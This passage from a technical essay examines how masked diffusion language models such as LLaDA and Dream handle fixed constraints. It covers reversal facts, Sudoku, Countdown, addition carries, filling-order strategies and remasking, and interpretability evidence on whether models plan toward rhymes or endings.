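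This condition matters for LLaDA and Dream because their supervised fine-tuning masks only the responses. If they learn a new fact at that stage from a question about A with the answer B, they are trained to predict B but never A. In the first training stage used by He and colleagues, masking could hide either name, but that stage lasted only three passes through the data. The second stage lasted 50 passes and also left the questions visible. This may have contributed to the poor reverse scores, though it doesn't explain why scores were so much lower for the company facts than for the family ones.

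Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity at the position of the missing name, once for "A to B" and once for "B to A". The two states were far apart in both kinds of model. If the models had a general operation for reversing a fact, the differences between these states might share a recognisable direction. To test this, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish these differences from those between two separate facts. For the autoregressive model, the classifier could not tell a reversal from a switch to an unrelated fact. For the masked model, it mainly confused reversals with switches to other facts about the same source. The researchers conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries, although a linear test can't rule out a more complicated connection.

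### Do the two accounts conflict?

Jeon and colleagues describe shared storage, and Coda-Forno and colleagues describe separate entries. The two descriptions are compatible because they refer to different pairs of predictions.

| Work | First prediction | Second prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | ? is the parent of Bob (answer: Alice) | Bob is the child of ? (answer: Alice) |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues | Alice is the parent of ? (answer: Bob) | Bob is the child of ? (answer: Alice) |

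In the first row, both predictions go from Bob to Alice and use the same value, $Y_{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}}$. In the second row, one prediction goes from Alice to Bob and the other from Bob to Alice. Even in the one-layer theory, these use two different values, $Y_{\text{Bob},\text{Alice}}$ and $Y_{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}}$, so we should expect separate entries. The internal states would also differ simply because they have to produce different names.

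The theory also predicts the zeros in the last column of the accuracy table. If training never hides Alice, the model never has to predict her from Bob, so training doesn't strengthen the value needed to answer the reverse question. On this reading, random masking makes the model learn the fact separately in each direction, and shared storage lets it use the Bob-to-Alice version when Bob moves to the other side of the gap.

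In the one-layer theory, masking Alice is enough to strengthen the useful value, but masking only the source did not reliably work for the masked model on simple facts. The deeper network may need practice with both names before it can retrieve what it has stored. To test this, it would help to repeat the experiment on LLaDA, fine-tuning it on facts in one direction while masking only the source, only the target or both, and comparing its internal states for the two questions whose answer is Alice.

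### Recalling a line and preparing for an ending

This evidence is encouraging for fixed endings because masked training lets a model use later text to predict earlier text. Without it, a name in the last sentence could hardly lead the model to write an associated name in the first. Clamping the ending also keeps the gap where it was in training, so filling it doesn't depend on the model's imperfect transfer to a new arrangement.

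However, recovering a name or a line of verse requires less than reorganising a passage. The missing item has one correct form, which the model has already learned, and the fixed item only has to cue it. When LLaDA supplies Wang Wei's line about the osmanthus flowers, it reproduces a line that the poet wrote to go with the next one, so it doesn't have to work out what would prepare for that next line.

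A model writing a new story has no original text to recall. If the story's fixed last sentence reveals that the gardener took the ring, the earlier text may need to give him a reason and an opportunity, and it can't leave him with an alibi. A model could pass every reversal test and still produce a story in which the gardener appears only in the final paragraph.

The poem test could measure something closer to this if it used newly written second lines. The model would write a first line for each, which it could not have memorised, and readers would then try to match the first lines to the second lines. If the readers did no better than chance, the model would be producing lines that fit any poem of the same kind. Better results than chance would show that the fixed line had shaped the content of the model's line.

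## Do the open positions rearrange to satisfy a fixed constraint?

Readers can disagree about whether a story has adapted to a fixed ending, because the ending seldom makes an earlier sentence strictly wrong. Sudoku leaves much less room for disagreement because the clues are fixed tokens, every open cell has to agree with all of them, and a short program can check the finished grid. The usual puzzle is a 9 × 9 grid in which each row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain each of the digits 1 to 9 once. Some experiments use a 4 × 4 grid with 2 × 2 boxes and the digits 1 to 4.

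### A row with a solution and a row without one

Suppose the top row of a small grid looks like this:

> 1 _ _ 4

The digits 2 and 3 are missing, and the row alone allows either order. If the second column already contains a 2, the first gap must be 3 and the other must be 2. Without the 2 in that column, an ideal model would give both digits equal probability in each gap, and a sampler that filled both gaps at once could write the same digit twice.

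Now suppose the user also forces a 2 into the first gap. The model can still complete the row as 1 2 3 4, but the second column then has two 2s, so no valid grid matches the fixed cells. Correct sampling is therefore undefined, because it selects among such grids. The network still outputs a probability for every digit in every masked cell, and the sampler still fills them all. If the canvas holds only the grid, it has no space for text noting the contradiction.

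A model that makes a mistake in the solvable version also produces an invalid grid, so we can't tell from the output alone whether the model failed or the constraint was impossible. Someone has to check separately whether a solution exists. This is easy for the small grids, which have only 288 valid solutions. It is harder for prose. A user might fix an opening in which the gardener is abroad until Friday and an ending in which he takes the ring from the house on Thursday, and no program can reliably detect the conflict.

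Even when a constraint is impossible to satisfy, we can learn from which rule the model breaks. Completing the row as 1 2 3 4 fits the neighbouring cells but breaks the column rule, much like text that reads smoothly beside a fixed sentence but contradicts one further away. The puzzles in the experiments below have solutions, so every invalid result is the model's failure.

### Early results on Sudoku and Countdown

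Small diffusion models did well on puzzles like these before LLaDA existed. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), by several of the researchers who later built Dream-7B, compared a diffusion model with an autoregressive one on Sudoku and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can reach 96 from 86, 28, 13 and 31 by adding 86 and 28 to get 114, subtracting 13 from 31 to get 18, and subtracting 18 from 114. The target acts much like a fixed ending, because the first two steps are useful only if the third can turn their results into 96.

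| Model | Sudoku | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 100% | 91.5% |
| Autoregressive | 20.7% | 45.8% |

The diffusion model reached these scores without search. But it was a small model built for these tasks, with a training loss that gave more weight to the critical tokens. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, trained a masked model with the ordinary loss on four-number Countdown puzzles from the same source, and it solved only 53.0 percent. The training sets and models also differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the loss.

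General-purpose models show a smaller advantage. *LaDiR* (2025), which proposes diffusion over internal representations, fine-tuned Llama 8B and LLaDA-8B on Countdown. Its method beat Llama by more than 25 percent and LLaDA by more than 20 percent, which suggests that LLaDA led Llama by only a few points.

### Choosing which cell to fill first

Filling order makes no difference to an ideal masked model, but it does to real networks, and Sudoku shows how much.

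Some Sudoku cells follow directly from the clues, such as the only empty cell in a row. Others depend on a long chain of deductions through the rest of the grid. The network has a fixed number of layers and makes each prediction in one pass, so it can't follow arbitrarily long chains. Random masking still produces many training examples that require them. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) examines the difference between training, which has to include these hard predictions, and sampling, which can avoid many of them by filling easier cells first. Each new digit then makes other cells easier. The paper studies a method that fills the position with the largest gap between the probabilities of its two most likely tokens. This did better than filling from left to right on puzzles such as Sudoku.

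He, Welleck and Fried (2026), in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, measured the effect of order in small models trained separately for each task. The tasks include completing a Sudoku puzzle, generating a valid Sudoku grid from scratch, and solving Countdown puzzles with five numbers. They also include zebra puzzles, in which the solver assigns people and their attributes to houses so that a list of clues holds.

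| Model and filling order | Sudoku puzzle | Sudoku from nothing | Zebra | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, most confident first | 80.2% | 86.4% | 96.9% | 27.3% |
| Masked diffusion, random order | 12.1% | 40.5% | 26.6% | 17.9% |
| Autoregressive | 5.5% | 27.4% | 54.7% | 2.6% |
| Autoregressive, trained to predict all later tokens | 53.6% | 78.3% | 68.8% | 8.6% |

Filling cells in order of confidence raised the Sudoku score from 12.1 to 80.2 percent. In random order, masked diffusion did less than half as well as the autoregressive model on zebra puzzles, although it could attend to every clue and every cell. The sampler therefore also has to postpone the cells that the network can't yet predict reliably.

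### LLaDA and Dream on small grids

Horvitz and colleagues gave 4 × 4 puzzles to general-purpose models without training them on Sudoku. The canvas had 32 positions.

| Filling order | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 36.1% | 17.3% |
| Blocks of 8, any order inside | 38.7% | 44.5% |
| Any order | 47.6% | 61.3% |

The autoregressive Llama 3.1 8B solved 2.1 percent of the puzzles. Free choice of order helped both diffusion models here, though it hurt them on word problems. The test probably had 191 puzzles, since every score corresponds to a whole number out of 191. If so, LLaDA solved 22 more puzzles with free order, a gain of a little over two standard errors, and Dream solved 84 more.

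Dream's result is surprising because the model started from autoregressive weights and is more sensitive to order than LLaDA on some other tasks. Evidently, starting from those weights doesn't stop it from using a free order when that helps.

The order of filling cells can't fully explain the diffusion models' lead over Llama, since both also beat it when they filled the grid from left to right. Horvitz and colleagues suggest that masked training may also help. But Dream still got nearly four in ten of these easy puzzles wrong in its best setting. In general-purpose models, the open cells often adapt to the clues, but not reliably.

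St Sauver found that written plans raised LLaDA's scores in mathematics but lowered its performance on 4 × 4 Sudoku. A plausible explanation is that the plans were either too vague, such as advice to use elimination, or so long that they took up space without giving the model anything to act on. Testing this would require short plans that name specific cells.

### Predictions at cells that are still masked

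At each step, the sampler commits only one or a few of the model's predictions and discards the rest. He et al. found that the discarded predictions are useful. While the network runs, each masked position has an internal state that other masked positions can attend to. In the row 1 _ _ 4, with a 2 elsewhere in the second column, the state at the first gap can come to represent 3 in an early layer. The second gap can use this in a later layer to settle on 2, before the sampler has written either digit. They call positions that the model predicts without committing "latent tokens".

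To test the importance of attention between masked positions, researchers trained a version of the model in which each masked position could attend only to itself and the visible tokens. When the most confident cell was filled first, accuracy fell from 80.2 to 68.1 percent on Sudoku puzzles and from 96.9 to 71.5 percent on zebra puzzles. The restricted model processed about half as many tokens.

He and colleagues also built a model that let them vary the number of latent tokens without retraining. Accuracy rose with this number in most settings, but one model trained on Sudoku puzzles showed no strong trend. Another model, trained only to generate complete grids, did show one when they fixed a puzzle's clues and let it fill the remaining cells, which is pure clamping. They suspect the two models differ because of their training data but have not tested this.

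The effect also appeared in ordinary text. Adding latent tokens to an existing model lowered its generative perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the output, from about 48 to 40. A standard masked model scored 36.5. Generative perplexity measures fluency, so the drop doesn't show that distant parts of the text became more consistent with one another.

#### The same mechanism in autoregressive models

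He and colleagues then trained a model to predict all the later tokens at once while still writing from left to right. It scored 53.6 percent on Sudoku puzzles, compared with 5.5 percent for the ordinary autoregressive model. It also beat masked diffusion in random order on every task except Countdown.

Extra computation alone doesn't account for this. On much larger grids, with 36 rows and columns, a model given the same additional masked positions but trained only on the next token got worse results as the number of positions increased. With training on all the masked tokens in the window, the results improved and approached those of masked diffusion. The positions seem to help only when the network has learned to predict what belongs in them.

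This result makes the two kinds of model less distinct, but the improved model is autoregressive only in the order in which it writes. It has the architecture of a masked diffusion model and attends to masked future positions. So a model working toward a fixed constraint benefits from predicting the text between its current position and the constraint, whether or not it can write there yet.

### When the most confident digit is wrong

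The confidence rule works only if, when the model is confident in a prediction, it has usually already worked out what that prediction depends on. Kim and No tested this with addition, where the problem fixes every digit of the answer and the dependencies are known exactly.

In 2457 + 3546 = 6003, the units add up to 13, so they send a carry to the tens. The tens and the hundreds each add up to 9, so each passes the carry on, and the thousands digit is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. The carry starts in the units, so the thousands column alone isn't enough to determine that digit.

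A network can do well without following such chains. In random numbers, a column adds up to 9 one time in ten, so the chance of eight such columns in a row at a given place is one in 100 million. A model that looks at only a few neighbouring columns will almost always be right and will learn to be confident. In the example, it might compute the thousands digit from that column alone, as 2 + 3 = 5.

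Kim and No gave LLaDA-8B-Base four worked examples, then tested it on 200 additions of 32-digit numbers for each chain length. The table shows how often the whole answer was correct.

| Filling order | Ordinary sums | Chain of 4 | Chain of 8 | Chain of 20 | Chain of 24 | Chain of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 97.5% | 94.5% | 91.5% |
| Units digit first | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
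| Random | 95.0% | 87.0% | 56.0% | 53.0% | 48.5% | 48.5% |

Filling in digits by confidence works much better than chance, but it causes errors that the same network doesn't make when it starts from the units. At a chain length of 28, the digit at the top of the chain was incorrect in 15 of the 17 wrong answers. LLaDA gave these digits an average probability of 0.96 and committed them while about half of the chain was still masked. Kim and No call this failure the confidence shortcut.

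LLaDA's internal states are a better guide than its confidence to what it can work out. Kim and No fitted a simple linear score to these states to identify digits whose incoming carry was already available nearby. When the sampler used this score to choose positions, LLaDA got 179 of 180 sums right, compared with 165 under the confidence rule. But the same technique made two of their three small models worse.

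#### Training on the sampler's own order

Some newer methods train a model on the kinds of partly filled canvas that the confidence rule produces. One of them, PUMA, reveals the correct tokens in the order of the model's confidence and trains on the result. Training a small addition model this way raised its error rate on chains of at least 28 columns from 0.8 to 9.2 percent. In 751 cases across chain lengths, the model committed the digit at the top of the chain before any digit in the chain, guessing the carry from that column alone. The guess was wrong in 310 of those cases. When the sampler filled the units first, the same model made no errors on the long chains tested.

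Sudoku gave the opposite result. On a set of very hard 9 × 9 puzzles, the confidence rule filled 62.9 percent of the blank cells correctly, compared with 56.5 percent for random order. PUMA raised the confidence rule's accuracy to 75.3 percent. The confidence rule also beat two orders taken from Sudoku-solving programs. Kim and No point out that a program may choose a cell so that it can guess the digit, test the consequences and go back if necessary. Copying the program's order doesn't give the model the ability to go back.

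These percentages count single cells, and a grid with a third of its blanks wrong is far from solved. The perfect Sudoku score reported in 2024 therefore probably reflects the difficulty of the puzzles as much as the method. On the hardest one percent of puzzles, an ordinarily trained model did no better when it followed the confidence rule (35.7 percent of cells correct) than when it filled cells in random order (37.0 percent).

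### Fixing half of a Countdown solution

Kim and No also took a correct Countdown solution, fixed a random half of its characters in place and let the model fill in the rest. Any valid solution counted as correct, even if it differed from the original.

| Training method | Only the numbers and target given | Half of a solution fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 53.0% | 99.7% |
| PUMA | 31.7% | 99.2% |

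The open positions adapted to the fixed characters almost perfectly, even in a model that solved fewer than a third of the puzzles by itself. Kim and No conclude that the PUMA model can use a partly specified solution but has trouble making consistent choices from the beginning.

The test is easier than it sounds, because few answers are possible once half the characters are in place. In "8_ + _8 = 114", for example, only 86 and 28 fit. Scattered characters also resemble the random masking used in training.

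With nothing fixed, the ordinarily trained model solved 98.1 percent of the puzzles with at least 11 known solutions, but only 19.0 percent of those with one to three. A target is easier to reach when there are more ways to reach it, so a story ending that almost any plot could lead to would be a poor test of a model's ability to prepare for it.

### Paths of unknown length

Some constraints fix both ends of an answer but not the distance between them. *Insertion Language Models* (Patel, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which several paths meet at a junction, like the arms of a star. The model receives all the connections in random order, a starting point and a target, and has to write the path from the start to the target. In the easy version, the arms have the same length and the path starts at the junction. In the other two versions, the arms vary in length and the path may start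 elsewhere.

Their insertion model has no masks. It begins with a short sequence and repeatedly chooses a token and where to insert it, so the text between two tokens can grow as needed.

| Model | Easy paths | Medium paths | Hard paths | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 32.3% | 75.0% | 23.0% | 81.2% |
| Masked diffusion | 100% | 36.5% | 21.0% | 82.6% |
| Insertion | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 90.0% |

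Masked diffusion solved every easy path but fell behind the autoregressive model when the lengths varied. On the medium paths, it got 90.6 percent of individual tokens right but only 36.5 percent of complete paths. We'd expect this if it often picked roughly the right points but put some of them in the wrong positions. The insertion model tended to work inwards from both ends and fill in the junction, the hardest part, late.

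The zebra result is weaker evidence against masked diffusion. In experiments by He and colleagues, a masked model solved 96.9 percent of puzzles from the same source when it first filled the positions it was most confident about. The setups differ, but part of the insertion model's lead may come from how Patel and colleagues sampled from the masked model. An autoregressive model that learned the solutions in a more favourable order also reached 91.2 percent, slightly above the insertion model.

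### Recovering from a wrong entry

Suppose the sampler, not the user, puts the 2 into the first gap of 1 _ _ 4, and this makes a solvable puzzle unsolvable. An ordinary masked sampler never changes a committed token, so it can't reach a valid solution even with more steps.

Small error rates per cell add up under this rule. If a sampler fills 50 blank cells and gets each one right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it completes only about 60 percent of the grids correctly.

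Remasking samplers put masks back over some committed tokens and predict them again with more of the canvas visible. It is hard to find the tokens that are wrong. ReMDM chooses tokens at random or by the model's confidence when it committed them, while PRISM trains an extra part of the network to score the quality of each token. Kim and No tried both methods on their small addition models, with chains of at least 28 columns. They also tried two ways of repairing a finished answer.

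| Correction | Random masking | PUMA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 90.1% |
| ReMDM, best of three versions | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| PRISM | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| Mask part of the finished answer and refill it | 99.7% | 96.5% |
| Check every digit of the finished answer in turn | 100% | 99.9% |

The last method masks one digit at a time and calculates how probable it is given all the others. It then rewrites the least probable digit and repeats. This removed almost all the errors, but each round requires 33 runs of the network. The network's confidence when it commits to a digit is a poor way to find these errors, because the shortcut produces wrong digits with high confidence.

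Checking one position at a time fails when several wrong entries depend on each other. If the row reads 1 2 3 4 and the sampler masks only the 2, no digit fits that cell, because 2 is the only digit missing from the row and the column already has one. The sampler has to mask the 3 as well before it can write 1 3 2 4.

Kim and No found this problem in a task where the model marks which cells of a maze lie on the path from start to finish. Wrong cells occurred in connected stretches, and 96.8 percent of the open cells next to a wrong cell were wrong too. On mazes with corridors of at least 60 cells, the ordinary model marked 93.0 percent correctly, and checking each cell in turn afterward did not change this. Filling the dead ends first raised accuracy to 100 percent.

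Some models can insert or delete positions to correct a gap of the wrong size, and models trained with random tokens in place of masks can replace a visible word directly. However, the sampler must not revise a span that the user has fixed. Revision can therefore undo the model's own mistake in the first gap, but if the user placed the 2 there, the grid remains unsolvable however often the sampler rewrites the other cells. Failure after many revisions doesn't prove that the constraint is impossible to satisfy, since the sampler may have reopened the wrong cells.

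### What the theory proves

Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ask which problems these models could solve with the best possible parameters. Their idealised model has a planner, which chooses the positions to fill at each step, and a predictor, which fills them. Both are Transformers, and the planner can reopen filled positions.

One theorem helps explain why filling order matters so much. If the sampler chooses positions at random and the network's probabilities are exactly right for every possible canvas, the model can solve only problems that the network could already solve in a single pass. This is because one possible canvas shows the question with everything else masked, and the network would have to be right about the answer there too. The model can solve harder problems when the sampler can choose easy positions first,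 because the network can then be wrong about canvases that never occur. This agrees with the Sudoku experiments, in which the network did badly in random order and well when the sampler could avoid the hard cells.

Filling several positions at once can save many steps. For example, if someone rearranges five cups 1,024 times, a masked model can find the final order in about 10 rounds by repeatedly combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a model that writes its reasoning one token at a time needs a number of steps proportional to the number of rearrangements.

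Other constraint problems don't divide up in this way. For Horn satisfiability, which asks whether a set of simple if-then rules can all hold at once, Svete and Sabharwal expect no such saving, again under standard assumptions. They also prove that a masked model whose number of steps and canvas size grow only polynomially with the problem can solve only problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Sudoku on grids of unlimited size is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such model can solve every grid.

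Svete and Sabharwal also prove that a model that can't reopen positions can imitate one that can, provided the canvas has extra space. It can write a corrected version elsewhere, leaving the mistake in place. A reasoning block above a fixed answer provides that space, but a canvas with exactly one position per Sudoku cell does not.

These results show what a model could do with suitable parameters, but not that training finds them. Svete and Sabharwal suspect that the planning their proofs require is difficult for Transformers to learn. They also prove that one network can do both jobs if its most confident position is always the right one to fill next. So the confidence rule is not limited in principle, and LLaDA's addition errors come from the probabilities it has learned.

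## Does adaptation to fixed text show that the model plans?

To plan a text, a writer must decide on something that will come later and then write the earlier parts so that they lead to it. In an experiment with a fixed ending, the experimenter has already chosen the ending, so good adaptation is evidence only that the model can write text that leads to it.

That half is far from trivial. In Ms. Warren's problem, for example, LLaDA corrected an earlier multiplication to suit the fixed answer. Sampling correctly around a fixed ending requires such changes. Some researchers in cognitive science and reinforcement learning define planning as a similar process, which they call "planning as inference", in which one assumes the goal has been achieved and infers which actions probably came before it. By this definition, a diffusion model that samples well around a fixed ending is planning, because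 it uses distant information to organise the whole text.

Adaptation to a fixed ending may not show that the model plans, because the experimenter chose the ending. Writing a story that leads to a given ending is hard, but a model could do it very well and still start its own stories without an ending in mind. Unlike in an unforced run, the fixed ending is on the canvas at every step, so the network can use it directly for each prediction and never has to represent an ending that isn't there yet.

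This makes failure more informative than success. A model that can't prepare for an ending already fixed in the text is unlikely to prepare for one that exists only in its internal states. If it can prepare for a fixed ending, we still have to find out whether it forms endings internally.

### Criteria for planning

A full test of planning has to show that the model represents the goal before writing it, that the earlier text changes when the experimenter changes the goal, and that these changes extend to text far from the goal.

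The first point alone is weak evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could probably predict its later outputs from its internal states, but the task requires no planning. They therefore say a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes it to write that word (forward planning) and also to write a context in which the word belongs (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas". This is backward planning only if the representation also helps to produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

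*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar rule. An internal feature counts as a plan if it encodes a later word, and if removing the feature changes at least one word in between and makes the later word disappear. Under both definitions, a plan may affect only one intermediate word, so for whole passages we also have to measure distance.

| Criterion | With a fixed ending | In an unforced run |
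|---|---|---|
| The model represents the goal early | The user puts the goal on the canvas | The experimenter has to find it in the model's predictions or internal states |
| Earlier text changes with the goal | Replace the ending and sample again | Alter the internal representation and sample again |
| The effect reaches far | Compare changes near the ending and far from it | Compare changes near the planned words and far from them |

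### Rhyme experiments on autoregressive models

Rhyming couplets suit such tests because the first line determines the sound of the second line's last word well before the model writes it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote that his hunger was "like a starving rabbit". When they suppressed the internal features for "rabbit", it wrote that his hunger was "a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. But Maar, Paperno and colleagues point out in *What's the plan?* (2026) that this evidence consisted of a few examples from one closed model.

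Maar and colleagues ran a larger and simpler version on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. It has four steps.

1. Collect first lines that end in one rhyme, such as "-ick", and others that end in a second rhyme, such as "-ain". Average the model's internal state at the end of the line for each group.
2. Subtract the old rhyme's average from the new one's, much as Cox and colleagues did with yes and no answers, and multiply by 1.5 to get a steering vector $s$.
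3. Add $s$ to the internal state at one token at the end of a new first line, and let the model write the second line.
4. Delete the first line and the last word of the second, and have the model supply a last word again.

The fourth step tests backward planning. With the first line gone, only the wording of the second line can suggest the rhyme.

The researchers generated 1,000 steered couplets for each of 20 pairs of rhymes. Steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the models rhymed correctly without it, except in some of the weakest models. For example, after a first line ending in "brick", one model's second line began "And stood for years, enduring". The line normally ended with "every trick", but when steered towards "-ain" the model favoured "sun and rain". In the fourth step, all 23 models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, and steered lines led to the new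 rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They identified features that represent rhyme sounds, reversed the sign and tripled the strength of those at the end of the first line, and added the features of another rhyme at seven times their normal strength. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 percent, so the features do affect the later word. But the rewritten line did not prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original line. When they removed the last word from each line and kept the feature changes in place, the model completed both with the new rhyme equally often.

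The two results may be compatible. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model chose the last word. The steering may have been enough to determine the rhyme, which would hide any help from the earlier words of the second line. Maar and colleagues' fourth step removes both the first line and the steering, so it can detect weaker preparation.

Both studies suggest that the models prepare only a short distance ahead. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads (components that move information between positions) accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect in four examples, and they mattered mainly towards the end of the second line. Qwen-3 typically starts the second line with little sign of a plan and retrieves the rhyme when features for "near the end of a line" become active. Its clearest planning reaches only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles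 financial records is", the largest Qwen-3 model represents "accountant" and therefore writes "an" instead of "a".

#### Information that the model doesn't use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished what a model represents from what it uses. They trained linear classifiers to predict the rhyming word from the internal state at the line break, on average eight tokens before the word. In the largest model of each of three families, the classifiers predicted the word much better from the line break than from the first position of the second line. In ordinary prose, the same technique predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did.

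They then replaced the state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 63 percent of runs, although the uncertainty is large (48 to 78 percent) because the test used only five pairs of prompts. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the state at the last word of the first line worked well in both of those models.

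So those two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but relied on the rhyme word in the prompt. They are much like a diffusion model with a fixed ending, since text that is already visible supplies the goal. Maar and colleagues steered most models at the last word of the first line, which may likewise only change which sound the model retrieves from the prompt. Such steering is good evidence that the model prepares for the rhyme as it writes the second line, but weaker evidence that it stores a separate plan.

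### Is there a goal in an unforced diffusion draft?

Nobody seems to have published a comparable rhyme experiment on a diffusion model, though researchers do steer these models. *DLM-Scope* (2026) adds the direction of a chosen feature to the internal state at every denoising step, and *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) measures when during the run an attribute's features grow. Like the rhyme studies, *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) uses differences between average states, which it applies in layers 9 to 24. These interventions push the output towards a general concept or attribute. They don't find a particular word the model was going to write, replace it, and check whether the text before it still leads there.

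Such a test is also harder to design for a diffusion model, because the effect of steering may depend on both the position and the denoising step, as *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes. In LLaDA, only the tokens on the canvas pass from one step to the next. If an experimenter alters the internal state at step 5, the change can affect step 6 only through the tokens the sampler commits at step 5. So a goal that is not yet on the canvas can't persist unless the network recomputes it at every step.

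DiffusionGemma does pass on more than tokens. For each position, it takes the average of the vectors for all vocabulary tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, and feeds it into the next step:

$$S^t=\mathrm{softmax}(\hat\ell^{\,t})\,W_E.$$

Here $\hat\ell^{\,t}$ contains the model's scores for each token at step $t$, and the rows of $W_E$ are the token vectors. A partly formed ending could therefore carry over from one step to the next before the sampler accepts any of its words.

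Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, tested what this channel carries. The model's benchmark scores did not change when they kept only the information about tokens with a probability above 3 percent. Even at the first step, more than 85 percent of those tokens matched or resembled words in the final text within ten positions. So the useful information is mostly a draft of the output, and any goal is likely to be readable there. These results are averages, though, and particular problems may depend on information that the restriction removes.

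Engels and colleagues also describe several drafts in which nobody had fixed an ending. The clearest early goal is the length of the response. If $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability of an end-of-text marker at position $i$, the expected length at step $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_t[L]=\sum_i\big(1-p_t^{(i)}\big).$$

When the user asked for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, the model predicted after one step that everything beyond position 55 would be empty, although most of the words were still uncertain. The final response had 50 tokens. But the prompt specified the number of sentences, and the researchers did not change the predicted length to see whether the text adjusted.

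In some programs, DiffusionGemma often settled the main loop of a function first and then filled in the variables and comments that come before it. This is a closer parallel to writing for a fixed ending, with the model fitting earlier text around later text it had generated itself. In another case, the model had to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before explaining why. It first predicted 9, then changed this to 8 three steps later, once the reasoning below had formed. (Nine would be correct if 400 itself counted.) The first answer did not act as a goal, because it was a provisional guess that the model revised to fit the reasoning.

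The researchers selected these cases because they were interesting, and they list how often such behaviour occurs as an open question. They also list swapping internal states between denoising steps, which could show whether an early draft causes what follows. They looked for drafts that held two responses with different meanings at once, but found convincing cases only where the alternatives differed in spacing.

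A rhyme test would be possible even in LLaDA. The experimenter could fix a rhyme word at the end of the second line for the first few steps, then mask it and let the run finish. If the word returned more often than it appears in ordinary runs, even with the first line masked, the text written in the meantime must have made it more likely. This would show whether a goal can persist through its effect on the canvas, though the experimenter would still have supplied the goal.

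### How far does the influence of later text reach?

The order in which LLaDA fills positions gives some reason to doubt that it organises whole texts at once. In *Early Decisions Matter*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct on GSM8K problems, giving it 256 positions to fill and letting it commit tokens in any order. It usually committed an end-of-text marker in the last position first. It then became confident about neighbouring positions, and the filling spread backwards towards the prompt. The researchers call this tendency to fill positions next to recently filled ones proximity bias. With 128 steps, end-of-text markers took up an average of 144.6 of the 256 positions.

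The direction in which a model fills in text depends on the setup. *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, with blocks of 32 positions, the same confidence rule filled Python programs in nearly left-to-right order. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma had a partial left-to-right tendency in most kinds of text and almost none in JSON.

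Kim and colleagues also measured how strongly the start of a run determines its result. For each problem, they generated 256 runs that differed only in which positions the model filled first. They chose up to 16 runs that ended in a correct answer and 16 that did not. From each, they kept the first 4 of the 32 steps, which commit 32 tokens (an eighth of the canvas), and completed the run eight times with added randomness.

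| Randomness from step 5 onwards | Beginning taken from a correct run | Beginning taken from an incorrect run |
|---|---|---|
| In the positions filled | 50.2% correct | 34.4% correct |
| In the tokens chosen | 69.1% correct | 36.1% correct |

Early tokens affect the result, but they don't necessarily reflect a plan. A run can fail because its first tokens leave too little room for the rest of the answer, or because the sampler can't revise them. Problem difficulty probably also explains part of the gap, since problems that LLaDA never solves contribute only incorrect beginnings.

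Proximity bias concerns the order in which a model fills positions, and a model that fills neighbouring positions first may still use distant text to predict them. However, *Masks Can Be Distracting* (Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that masked diffusion models use relevant information better when it is close, even though they attend in both directions. In models trained from scratch, adding many masks further weakened their use of the context. *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that tokens generated far from the input often become irrelevant or repetitive. These conditions occur together when a long unfilled gap precedes a fixed ending, because the ending is far from the opening and many masks separate them.

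None of these experiments measures how the influence of a fixed ending falls with distance. One could do so by masking the whole gap, running the network once with ending $a$ and once with a different ending $a'$ of the same length, and comparing the predictions at each position:

$$D(d)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x^{i}\mid c,a)\;\big\|\;p_\theta(x^{i}\mid c,a')\big)\Big].$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $i$ is the position $d$ tokens before the ending, and the average is over many prompts and pairs of endings. If $D(d)$ were near zero beyond 50 tokens, the ending would have little direct effect on individual predictions at those distances. The measure can miss effects on combinations of words, similar to the way a fixed total links the values of two dice.

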